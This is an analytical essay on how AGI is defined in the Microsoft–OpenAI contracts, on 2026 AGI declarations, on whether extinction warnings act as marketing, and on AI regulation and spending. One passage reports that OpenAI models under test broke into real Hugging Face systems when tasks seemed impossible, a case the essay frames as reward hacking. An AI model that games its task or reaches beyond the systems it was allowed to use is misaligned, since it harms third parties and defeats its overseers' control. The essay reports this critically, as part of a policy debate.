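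Musk's claim had some basis, because GPT-4 met the looser standard that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had used. But GPT-4 failed the Charter's test, since it could not outperform people at most paid work. A judge would have had to choose between these definitions before considering any evidence about the model.

No judge did so in that case. Musk withdrew it in June 2024, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it. He sued again in federal court that August, mainly over whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

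Musk's suit complicates the idea that companies exaggerate their progress towards AGI whenever they can. If Musk had won, a court would have ruled that OpenAI had achieved its mission of building AGI, yet OpenAI fought the claim. A critic can reply that OpenAI had a financial reason to fight it, since Microsoft's support was worth more to the company than that recognition. That is plausible, but it means a financial interest in AGI can lead a company to deny having built it as well as to promise it.

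### The expert panel

In September 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced a non-binding memorandum with OpenAI on the next phase of their partnership, and a full agreement followed on 28 October. According to OpenAI (2025), the company could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would now have to verify the declaration.

OpenAI still gained from declaring AGI early, if the panel agreed. Verification would end the revenue share, Microsoft's exclusive rights, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. Microsoft still gained from delay, but less than before. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 and covered models built after AGI. It also owned roughly 27 percent of OpenAI, so it would own, very roughly, 27 cents of every dollar of shared revenue that OpenAI no longer paid it.

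The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* objected that the companies did not say who would sit on the panel of outsiders, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, showed in a joint podcast that they did not agree on a definition. The panel resembles the independent assessor that defenders of AGI want, and it may be honest even though the buyer and seller appoint it together, but nobody else can check its verdict without knowing the standard.

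The extension of Microsoft's rights beyond AGI is probably better evidence for the critics' case than the $100 billion figure, which has received most of their attention. The original clause worked against an investor's interests by excluding AGI from Microsoft's rights, so that the non-profit could use it for everyone's benefit. In October 2025 OpenAI gave up much of that protection in a deal that also let it become a more conventional company. Fortune reported that the deal lifted a restriction on raising capital that dated from 2019.

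OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, argued in defence that the non-profit still controlled the company and now held shares in it, so it would have more money for good causes if the company succeeded. He may be right that this will do more good than the old clause would have done. But the old clause offered a different kind of protection by limiting who could own AGI, while the shares give the non-profit a bigger budget if AGI sells well.

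On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon. A joint statement published by OpenAI (2026) the same day said that this did not affect Microsoft's rights, and that the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it had not changed. Each company's interests were therefore the same as in October. The statement didn't give the definition.

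### What OpenAI gave up in April 2026

Two months later the companies changed the terms after all. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that it would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft kept its licence through 2032 but lost its exclusivity, and OpenAI could now sell all its products through any cloud provider. The announcement did not mention AGI. Willison and the news site The Verge both concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause no longer applied. Neither company could now gain under the contract from an early or late declaration of AGI.

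OpenAI had given up a right that could have been very valuable. Under the October terms, if the panel had verified AGI in late 2026, OpenAI could have stopped sharing revenue about four years before 2030. If, hypothetically, it earned $50 billion a year and still owed 20 percent, verification would have saved it $10 billion a year. A company whose leaders were sure that they would soon have AGI, and that the panel would agree, would have wanted a lot in return for giving up that right.

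The cap on payments and the freedom to sell through other clouds may have been worth more to OpenAI than the right to stop paying. Its leaders may also have expected AGI soon but doubted that a panel would ever agree that it had arrived, or feared years of argument with Microsoft. Or they may have been less confident about AGI than they sounded. The terms alone cannot show which explanation is right. The negotiators' estimates of when AGI would arrive, if they became public, would be better evidence of what OpenAI believed than anything its executives have told journalists.

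### The declarations of September 2026

On 3 September, a little over four months after the clause ended, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report in The New Stack that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether this was a formal declaration of AGI, Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

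Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society noted that neither man named a test.

Journalists supplied definitions of AGI for Brockman, and they chose different ones. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, wrote that OpenAI means systems generally smarter than humans. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* used the Charter's definition, which concerns economically valuable work, and noted that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of such work. OpenAI therefore announced the AGI era without giving a result from the test closest to its own best-known definition, though the omission does not show that Astra did badly on that test.

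OpenAI may have declared AGI once it had nothing to lose by doing so. Siegler takes roughly this view, writing that AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI had no reason not to use it. On paper, an earlier declaration would have saved OpenAI money, but it would also have meant a dispute with Microsoft and, from October 2025, an examination by a panel, which OpenAI might fail. After April 2026, Brockman could welcome everyone to the AGI era without the panel's approval.

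The declaration may even have benefited OpenAI financially. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* notes that Astra arrived ahead of a planned stock market listing, while cheaper Chinese models were affecting arguments about what OpenAI was worth. A company with cheaper competitors has an obvious reason to say that its product belongs to a new era. The same article says, however, that Brockman may well be right.

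The other explanation is that Astra was better than earlier models. OpenAI reported near-perfect results on several difficult tests, and Astra completed one set of computer tasks in about half the time its predecessor needed. ARC Prize found that Astra solved 96 percent of the levels in its games in fewer actions than the median person. People who had doubted earlier models could reasonably have changed their minds.

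Altman's remarks in July slightly support this second reading. The clause had ended three months earlier, and declaring AGI would have had just as little downside for OpenAI. But according to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, he said only that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6 was near the threshold. If the end of the clause were the whole explanation, he could have claimed AGI then. However, OpenAI may have been saving the claim for a product launch.

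Brockman's own account is vaguer than either reading. 卜's *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型* summarises an interview recorded before the launch, in which he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. If he couldn't say which of the three it was, the technology alone did not settle when to announce AGI. But this vagueness doesn't make him wrong, since a person can also be right that a child has become an adult without being able to name the week it happened.

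The two readings are compatible. A better model made the claim believable, and the end of the clause meant that OpenAI no longer had to prove it to anyone. The readings would have implied different behavior if Astra had been ready in March 2026. OpenAI would then have had to choose between asking the panel to verify AGI, which would have shown real confidence, and staying quiet. Even then, Brockman might have avoided the choice by stating only an opinion. His remark in the same interview, "For me personally, I do think we're there", might not have counted as a declaration under the old contract.

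### Huang's two declarations

The AGI clause cannot explain what Huang said, because Nvidia was not a party to it. He had also announced the arrival of AGI once before, in March 2026, a month before the clause ended, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. That time he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw as evidence, and he thought an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia.

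Between the two announcements, on an earnings call in late August, Huang called the milestone senseless. He said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, and that what mattered was that AI was producing profitable work and needed more computing power. Eleven days later, he again declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Huang noted that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips and that another 400,000 would soon be running.

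Huang has said both that AGI has arrived and that it is a senseless milestone, and either way he concludes that the world needs more chips. His declarations are therefore close to worthless as evidence, since he would probably recommend chips whatever the state of AI. They also suggest that the term "AGI" matters less to Nvidia's sales than critics of AGI suppose, because he made much the same pitch while dismissing it.

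Nvidia's interest in selling chips also doesn't explain why Huang made his declarations in 2026, since the company wanted to sell chips just as much in 2023. The improvement in AI agents is an obvious candidate. Monroe (2026), in *The AGI Inquisition*, instead proposes that the industry is desperate because fuel is scarce and communities are resisting data centres. Both pressures may be real, but he offers no evidence that either led Huang or Brockman to speak.

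### Executives who avoid the word

Altman is among the people with the most to sell, yet he has repeatedly disparaged the term "AGI", which would be surprising if it were mainly a sales pitch. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* quotes him writing in January 2025 that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". By August he thought it was "not a super useful term". *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026) reports that a few days before OpenAI's president announced the AGI era, Altman told a podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and more or less "an irrelevant marketing term".

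Self-interest could explain each remark, but it fits praise and scorn equally well, so it doesn't predict either. In January 2025 OpenAI was renegotiating with Microsoft, and confidence about AGI was a reminder that Microsoft's licence might end. In August OpenAI had just released GPT-5, which nobody at the company was calling AGI, so playing down the goal helped. Altman may just have found, as many researchers have, that the word causes more arguments than it settles.

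The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* describes it as ironic that Altman and Nadella dismissed the term while tying billions of dollars to it. Nadella had objected in February 2025 to companies declaring their own AGI milestones. His objection was sensible, and it also suited Microsoft, which stood to lose rights if OpenAI declared one.

As an alternative, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set a goal in late 2025 of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They said that they would "define what that means" when the time came. This goal is more specific than AGI usually is, because it has a date and describes a job, but OpenAI can hardly miss the target if it sets the definition only when claiming success.

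Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". In *Machines of Loving Grace* he complained that "AGI" had picked up too much science fiction and hype, and he described powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields that could work by itself for days or weeks at a time. Anthropic has raised enormous sums even though he avoids the term "AGI", so the term can't be essential to raising money. The promise of something very like AGI may still be essential, and critics who say the term's function is to raise money would do better to make that claim about the promise.

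Other executives have switched from "AGI" to "superintelligence", as Son did at the White House and Zuckerberg did when he explained Meta's data centres. This might be the new promise that critics expect when the old one is due to be fulfilled. But the idea also has an older and more innocent source in the researchers who took up AGI when it was unfashionable. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that they always expected machines to pass the human level and keep improving. Goertzel told him that the human level is "an arbitrary point".

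Musser also describes how people have conflated the two ideas. Agüera y Arcas, now a vice president at Google, complained to him that many people who say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine is conscious. Agüera y Arcas separates breadth from skill, as Google DeepMind's levels do, so he counts even the earliest, barely articulate large language models as general. By his definition, AGI already existed before September 2026, so it did not need to be announced then.

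This confusion has pushed the standard for AGI upwards, which is awkward for a company that wants to claim success. But the standard was also moving before there was much money in AGI, so money can't be the only reason it moves. Musser recalls that whenever machines mastered something new, such as chess or Go, the field redrew the boundary to keep people separate from machines. He thinks the leading companies now want to erase that boundary.

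### The word and the concept

In the agreements between Microsoft and OpenAI, the definition of AGI did follow the money. It changed when the companies renegotiated, and in their announcements neither company attributed the change to a discovery about intelligence. Critics can meet Elster's demand for a mechanism in this case, because the companies bargained over the terms. But the definition did not always move in OpenAI's favour, since the $100 billion condition and the panel both made it harder for OpenAI to claim AGI. Critics who say that the industry adjusts the word to suit itself should allow for companies with opposing interests in the definition.

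Similarly, an insurer may rewrite its policies after a wet year so that fewer events count as a "flood". Its customers have good reason to be angry, and to read their next policy carefully. But the new wording is not evidence of how high the river rose, which a hydrologist can still measure with a gauge.

The contracts are equally uninformative about the concept of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 in the same month that Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on their panel, and its score would have been the same if the companies had kept the $100 billion test or had no contract at all. If the lawyers had written "Milestone A" instead of "AGI", Microsoft and OpenAI would have fought over it just as hard, and nobody would have taken the dispute as evidence about minds.

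They chose the term "AGI" deliberately, though. The clause let OpenAI tell the public that its most important invention would not belong to an investor. But the public has little reason to trust a promise that depends on a private definition, because only the people who made the promise can tell whether they have kept it. Regulators could require a company that makes such a promise to publish the definition with it, without taking a view on whether machines think.

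## Whether warnings about AGI help the companies that build it

The companies that promise AGI also warn that it could kill everyone. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's president welcomed the AGI era as the company released Astra. Five days later, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives. Some critics regard such warnings as advertising, because a machine that could end humanity must be very powerful, and investors want powerful products. Others believe the warnings and blame the danger on the pursuit of profit.

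### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) quotes his definition, "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Such critics take their picture of the technology from the people selling it, and their alarm makes that picture more believable because it implies that the technology works.

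Vinsel's complaint is mainly about critics, not companies. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 follow-up in which he faults progressive academics who condemn technology's harms but study fashionable inventions that few people use yet. Others, such as Vice, applied the word "criti-hype" to predictions that AGI will fire all the nuclear missiles.

A warning is criti-hype only if it relies on exaggerated claims about the technology. If the love potion works, the campaigner is right, and the free publicity is an unfortunate side effect. A critic who uses the term therefore has to show separately that the danger is unreal or overstated.

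Richard Seymour argues in his Jacobin article that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. Researchers may say that a model "wants" something because this helps them predict what it will do, but in his view people who warn about AGI treat this figure of speech as a real cause, able to produce further goals such as avoiding being switched off. He is right that the language can mislead. But a system can cause harm without wanting anything, just as a thermostat with a broken sensor can go on heating a house until something catches fire.

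Seymour accepts that the people giving the warnings believe them. He argues that warnings of extinction still help the companies, because they present the companies' work as supremely important and worth unprecedented investment, and draw attention away from the damage AI already does. He adds that the danger gives believers a reason to continue, since they think less scrupulous people would build the technology if they stopped.

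J. P. Meyboom makes a similar charge against Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in the New Republic article *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*. In January 2026 Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay about dangers including rogue AI systems and extreme concentration of wealth. Seventeen days later Anthropic raised $30 billion. Meyboom calls the essay "a pitch deck too" because investors can read "the most consequential technology in history" as a promise of profit and "we are the responsible ones" as a reason to choose Anthropic over its rivals.

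That reading is plausible, but the seventeen-day gap is weak evidence for it. Investors had probably been discussing a deal of that size before the essay appeared. Anthropic also raises money so often that almost anything it publishes comes shortly before or after a deal.

### Whether extinction sells

The economics writer Noah Smith thinks the warnings are terrible advertising. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, Smith (2026) imagines a salesman for the Cursed Microwave company, whose oven cooks perfectly but also paralyses the whole family. The company puts the chance that its ovens will destroy the human race at between 2 and 25 percent. Smith says he would show the salesman out and call the FBI. Sam Altman and Amodei have given roughly the same odds of disaster from AI.

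The joke works against the idea that talk of extinction sells subscriptions, but less well against the idea that it attracts investors. Investors aren't buying the product for their own use, and people who invest in explosives aren't put off by hearing that explosives are powerful.

If warnings about extinction raised share prices, the executives with the most to gain should give them more often, but many have played down the risk instead. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI arriving. All three companies have spent heavily on AI.

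A critic could answer that a start-up needs to sound important, whereas Meta and Amazon are already famous and have more to lose from regulation. Altman's public statements fit this explanation for a while. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By 2024, when OpenAI was rich, his essay "The Intelligence Age" did not mention extinction. But in September 2026, when OpenAI was even richer and preparing to list its shares, Altman addressed the United Nations Security Council. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's models, also spoke there. In his open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he describes Altman's speech as very similar to his own.

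The science writer Philip Ball goes further than Seymour and argues, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, that the AI industry itself has imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. The industry has given the story a much larger audience but did not invent it. Alan Turing, who died in 1954, was already worried about machines that could outthink people, and Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper on AGI was a warning about war.

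Brian Merchant, who traced OpenAI's use of the term "AGI" through its fundraising, has often accused the industry of "doom marketing". He still does, and he doesn't believe that AI will exterminate anyone. But in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, Merchant (2026) thinks the fear may now strengthen opposition to the companies. When their executives talked about extinction in 2023, people could dismiss them as eccentrics. By 2026 the public had seen the data centres, the threat to jobs and repeated headlines about models out of control, and was more ready to be angry. If Merchant is right, the same warning may have helped the companies in 2023 and harmed them three years later. Whether warnings help the companies would then depend on the audience and the time, and critics couldn't establish once and for all that they do.

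### The case that profit is the reason to be afraid

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI. He accepts much of what the critics say about money, but he thinks that AGI is real and close, and that companies want it for a reason that should frighten people.

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, defines AGI as the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people. Many existing systems have one or two of these properties. A chess program is highly intelligent in his sense but narrow, and a general-purpose chatbot may still need a person to direct it. A system with all three could do a person's whole job, and Aguirre says companies want AGI because it could replace workers "largely or entirely". The world economy produces about $100 trillion a year, so a company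 that captured even 1 percent of that would gain $1 trillion a year.

The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow, whom Willison (2025) quotes, gives almost the same account of what the companies tell investors. In the pitch he describes, an AI takes over someone's job, the boss keeps half of the salary, and the AI company gets the other half. Doctorow uses this to explain why investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI. On this account, the pitch is about wages, and warnings of extinction add nothing to it except perhaps a sense of scale.

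If that is the pitch, the profit motive pushes companies towards the most dangerous design. A tool that helps an accountant may sell well, but a system that replaces the accountant is worth more, and it has to act without supervision. Aguirre argues that a system with all three properties would be inherently uncontrollable, and that competition between companies and between countries stops any of them from slowing down.

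Aguirre wants governments to put hard limits on the computing power anyone can use to train and run AI, and to make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine the three properties. Companies could still sell what he calls Tool AI, which may be very capable but lacks at least one of them. Tool AI is close to the well-scoped systems that Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres propose, although they regard fears like Aguirre's as part of the ideology they criticise.

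Aguirre's argument is weakest where he relies on the companies. He counts their leaders' belief that AGI is near as evidence, partly because they have seen models that the public hasn't. He also writes that there is no controversy about the risk among those building AI, but Zuckerberg and Nadella, who were building it too, are counterexamples. His main point doesn't depend on what the companies say about dates, because a firm has an obvious reason to want software that can replace its staff, whether or not it can get it soon.

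Some writers on the left have reached similar conclusions, so it is evidently possible to dislike the companies and still believe their warnings. Eight days before it published Seymour's article, Jacobin ran *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), which treats the dangers as real and says that managing them will mean taking on the industry's concentrated power. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) tells readers of The Nation to be afraid and calls for aggressive regulation.

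### Whether reckless expansion is the greater threat

*Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the warnings are wrong. Its six authors, who include the computer scientist Julian Togelius, argue that a high estimate of the risk of extinction depends on expecting AGI soon, that this expectation is baseless, and that any rational estimate should therefore be "minuscule".

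Hattiangadi and colleagues are replying to a paper by Alan Chan, Bengio and others, which predicts that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028 and then improve itself very quickly. They object that progress depends on many things, such as chip design and sources of data, any of which could hold it up. They say that nobody has a precise plan for building AGI, so the companies are counting on AI to find one. They ask why AI should succeed at this when the people building it have not.

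The point about bottlenecks is a good reason to doubt the 2028 date. The rest of the argument would also rule out things that have already happened. Mathematicians who failed for decades to prove a theorem didn't know how to build the proof either, and models have since found several such proofs. Hattiangadi and colleagues also move from calling imminent AGI "highly uncertain" to calling the danger vanishingly small, but uncertainty about whether something will happen isn't a reason to think it almost certainly won't.

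Hattiangadi and colleagues make a better argument when they hold OpenAI entirely responsible for the incident that started much of the alarm. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable software. According to them, the company had trained the models to be highly persistent, removed many safeguards and left the models running for weeks with too little supervision. When tasks seemed impossible, the models broke into real systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. News reports said that the models had "gone rogue". Hattiangadi and colleagues call the break-in reward hacking, which means completing a task in a way that the designers did not intend, and they point out that even a robot vacuum cleaner can do it.

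It is right to blame OpenAI for the incident, and the word "rogue" makes that harder. But the incident is hardly reassuring, since people who fear AGI are often afraid that a capable system will pursue a task by means nobody chose, even without malice.

Hattiangadi and colleagues see the race itself as the more serious threat. They expect AI to use 3 percent of the world's energy by 2030, with most of the additional energy coming from fossil fuels, at a time when they say emissions need to fall by 18 percent before the end of the decade. On these figures, most of the necessary cuts would have to come from the other 97 percent of energy use, but AI's growth still makes the target harder to reach. People who fear the emissions and people who fear AI itself have much the same reason to want slower expansion, so they could support a policy that reduces both threats without agreeing on which is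 greater.

### What a marketing theory can explain

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on the first stage of training models. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and also wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt."

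Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have become entitled to his shares. He therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, which makes his warning more credible. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had accused OpenAI of irresponsibility too, in a post with more than 115 million views. He also probably wasn't inventing a scandal, since he told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, only that he feared it would come under pressure to do so.

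The claim that companies encourage warnings about AGI for their own benefit can't explain the resignation, but the claim that such warnings benefit them regardless of motive might still apply. Anthropic could benefit from a resignation it did nothing to arrange, much as Google benefited from Blake Lemoine's claims about LaMDA.

The reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of making AI act as people intend) at Anthropic, is harder to read as advertising. He agreed with Coxon, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. According to Meyboom, Anthropic markets itself as the responsible AI company. Admitting that it has no plan undermines that pitch, though a reputation for candour might help it recruit. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team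 to hold AI companies accountable*, says that Hubinger, his former manager, has worked on these problems for almost a decade and started long before anyone got rich from language models.

Newport, a blogger who usually writes against AI hype, quotes another Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, as writing that more senior staff tend to be more concerned. Senior staff usually see more of the unreleased models, but they also tend to own more shares, so the pattern is consistent both with sincere warnings and with self-interested ones. Newport concludes that employees of an American company are claiming to build a weapon of mass destruction and have no interest in stopping, which is not a reaction that a marketing department would want.

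Bengio's open letter, published in October, asks people who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. He admits that for years he played down the danger through "motivated reasoning", because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. His example is a problem for those who suspect only the motives of people who warn, because his wish to keep doing enjoyable and prestigious work biased him towards reassurance.

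Bengio also has something to promote. In his letter, he recruits for LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI, and says Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to its work. Sceptics may fairly discount his confidence in LawZero. But the letter encourages people to leave OpenAI and Anthropic, and if it succeeded, those companies would lose the staff they find hardest to replace.

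Politicians have also acted on the warnings. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to twenty years. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, which is closer to the usual meaning of AGI. If Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is right that AGI has arrived, the new department might have to destroy a system that OpenAI already owns.

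No company would choose to provoke such a law with its own advertising. But the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). A cynical executive could therefore accept the risk for the sake of the attention. However, the same article names current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who endorsed the bill, and it is hard to see how banning their employers' main project would raise the value of their shares.

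### Whether the warnings distract from present harms

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, who call AI a con, were dismayed by Sanders's change of focus. Their May 2026 podcast episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), was about a panel he had held on the existential threat of AI. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) makes the related argument that AI is already doing damage in war, health care and education. The worry is that attention is limited, so people preoccupied with extinction have less left for problems like a faulty medical program.

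Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms in a 2025 paper in PNAS. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. People were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

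This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument. It can't settle the whole question, because reading a few headlines is different from living through months of coverage. More importantly, even if people can worry about both risks at once, a legislature has limited time to debate them. A senator might care just as much about biased software as before and still spend that time on extinction risk instead.

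In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with fifteen hours of testimony. She grouped the statements into themes and looked for ideas that industry witnesses introduced and senators took up. She found three, none of them about extinction: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies developing it serve the nation's values.

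The promises often became firmer as senators repeated them. Altman told the first hearing that AI might "one day" help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that OpenAI's systems couldn't do so yet. At the next hearing, the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". The belief that AI is unstoppable had a more direct effect. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away and knew that experts had called for a pause, but he compared the industry to a gold rush and said he didn't think a pause would happen.

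So the warnings reached him, and fatalism, more than fear, kept a pause from being considered. The subcommittee also held whole hearings on journalism and on faked election material, both present-day problems.

Leach set out to find ideas that served the industry, so her three themes are not a neutral count of everything people said. She says in one place that ten of sixteen witnesses came from industry, a clear majority, but elsewhere she counts 21 people, which would make ten slightly less than half. Neither problem affects the quotations, which show that the industry helped itself most with the cheerful things it told the Senate.

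Neither study tests Vinsel's complaint about academics, though researchers who write about superintelligence do have less time to write about the software used to decide who gets a loan.

### What the companies asked for

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve the industry instead. Critics suspect that warnings about AGI are a step towards it. In their account, a company frightens politicians and then proposes a licence that costs, say, $5 million, which OpenAI could easily afford but a start-up with five employees could not.

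Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. At the same hearing he said that new laws should not stop innovation by smaller companies and open-source projects. Leach regards this argument as a familiar way for large firms to defend their own freedom. A witness from IBM opposed regulating the technology itself and wanted rules only for particular uses. Two years later Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a company releases a model would be "disastrous". This reversal makes it less likely that the 2023 warning was meant to win OpenAI a protective licence.

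A California bill, SB 1047, offered a test of whether warnings about AGI help the companies that build it. The bill would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have made large developers publish safety plans, protected whistleblowers and increased the companies' liability for disasters. Such a law burdens the leading companies and spares start-ups, whereas critics fear a licence that would do the reverse. Research Money's *AI development is like speeding in a car* reports that nearly all of the American technology industry opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Opponents included OpenAI, Google and Meta. Anthropic asked for amendments, including limits on the state's power to act before a disaster, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

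A year later, Anthropic endorsed a milder California law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic was already publishing its own framework. It is easy for a company to support a rule it already follows, especially if its competitors don't follow it.

The best evidence for the critics is a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico printed on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web, the bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Organisations that evaluate models would have needed no licence, and the bill would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and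 promised to rewrite it.

A company's private draft shows what it wants better than an essay addressed to humanity does. This draft would have protected every developer, including Anthropic, from stricter laws, but it would not have kept start-ups out of the market. It looks very mild next to the estimate by Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, that the chance of extinction is more than one in ten. His employer proposes that officials should have to prove a catastrophe is imminent before they can intervene. Meyboom had similarly complained that the remedies in Amodei's essay were reasonable but didn't match the danger it described.

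Anthropic could answer that a weak law is better than none, and that Congress and the president would accept nothing stronger. That may be true, but a company that proposes a compromise before anyone else has made demands will usually end up with terms it likes. The mismatch between the company's warnings and the law it supports also doesn't show that the warnings are insincere. Tobacco executives who privately believed, correctly, that cigarettes caused cancer still lobbied against restrictions.

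Much of the industry's political money goes to people who don't warn about AGI. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were backing a new political group with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. Smith says Anthropic has spent heavily on lobbying for more government control. He mentions the suspicion that such companies only want to protect their position, but he thinks their fears are sincere, and the same lobbyist could have both motives.

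The request to exempt AI companies from competition law so that they can slow down together deserves particular suspicion, even from people who share the fear behind it. Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, points out that companies could be prosecuted for such an agreement, and he would like them to have legal protection. But the agreement could also work as a cartel, letting the companies cut costs and keep prices up without making anyone safer. Benton's own answer is outside inspection, with compulsory reports of accidents and near misses. A government could make the exemption conditional on inspection and withdraw it from any company that refuses.

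## Whether the spending on AGI is being wasted

Inspectors can check whether an AI company is careful with its models, but not whether the models are worth what they cost. In June 2026, the largest cloud companies looked likely to invest more than $700 billion that year (Ma, 2026, *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines*). By late October, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expected to invest between $720 billion and $740 billion. They spent more than $210 billion between July and September, 84 percent more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

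Critics who call this a boondoggle may have any of three questions in mind:

- Capability: can the systems do what their makers promised?
- Return: will the systems earn back what they cost?
- Public value: does the public gain more than it would from other uses of the money?

Whether a project works, whether it makes money and whether it benefits the public can have different answers. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound, as its designers had promised, but the British and French governments never recovered what they spent on developing it. A cigarette factory works and makes money but leaves the public worse off. A sewer may never make a profit and still be worth far more to a city than it cost.

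Critics who thought that AI didn't work had little need to ask separately whether it would make money and whether it would help anyone, because a machine that does nothing useful will do neither. The results of 2026 have made it necessary to separate the two questions.

### What each side predicted

Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, argued in *The AI Bubble and the U.S. Economy* (2025) that language models had reached their peak, and that more chips and data centres would bring them no closer to AGI. Storm concluded that a speculative bubble was "about to burst" and that the United States had made a losing bet on reaching AGI before China.

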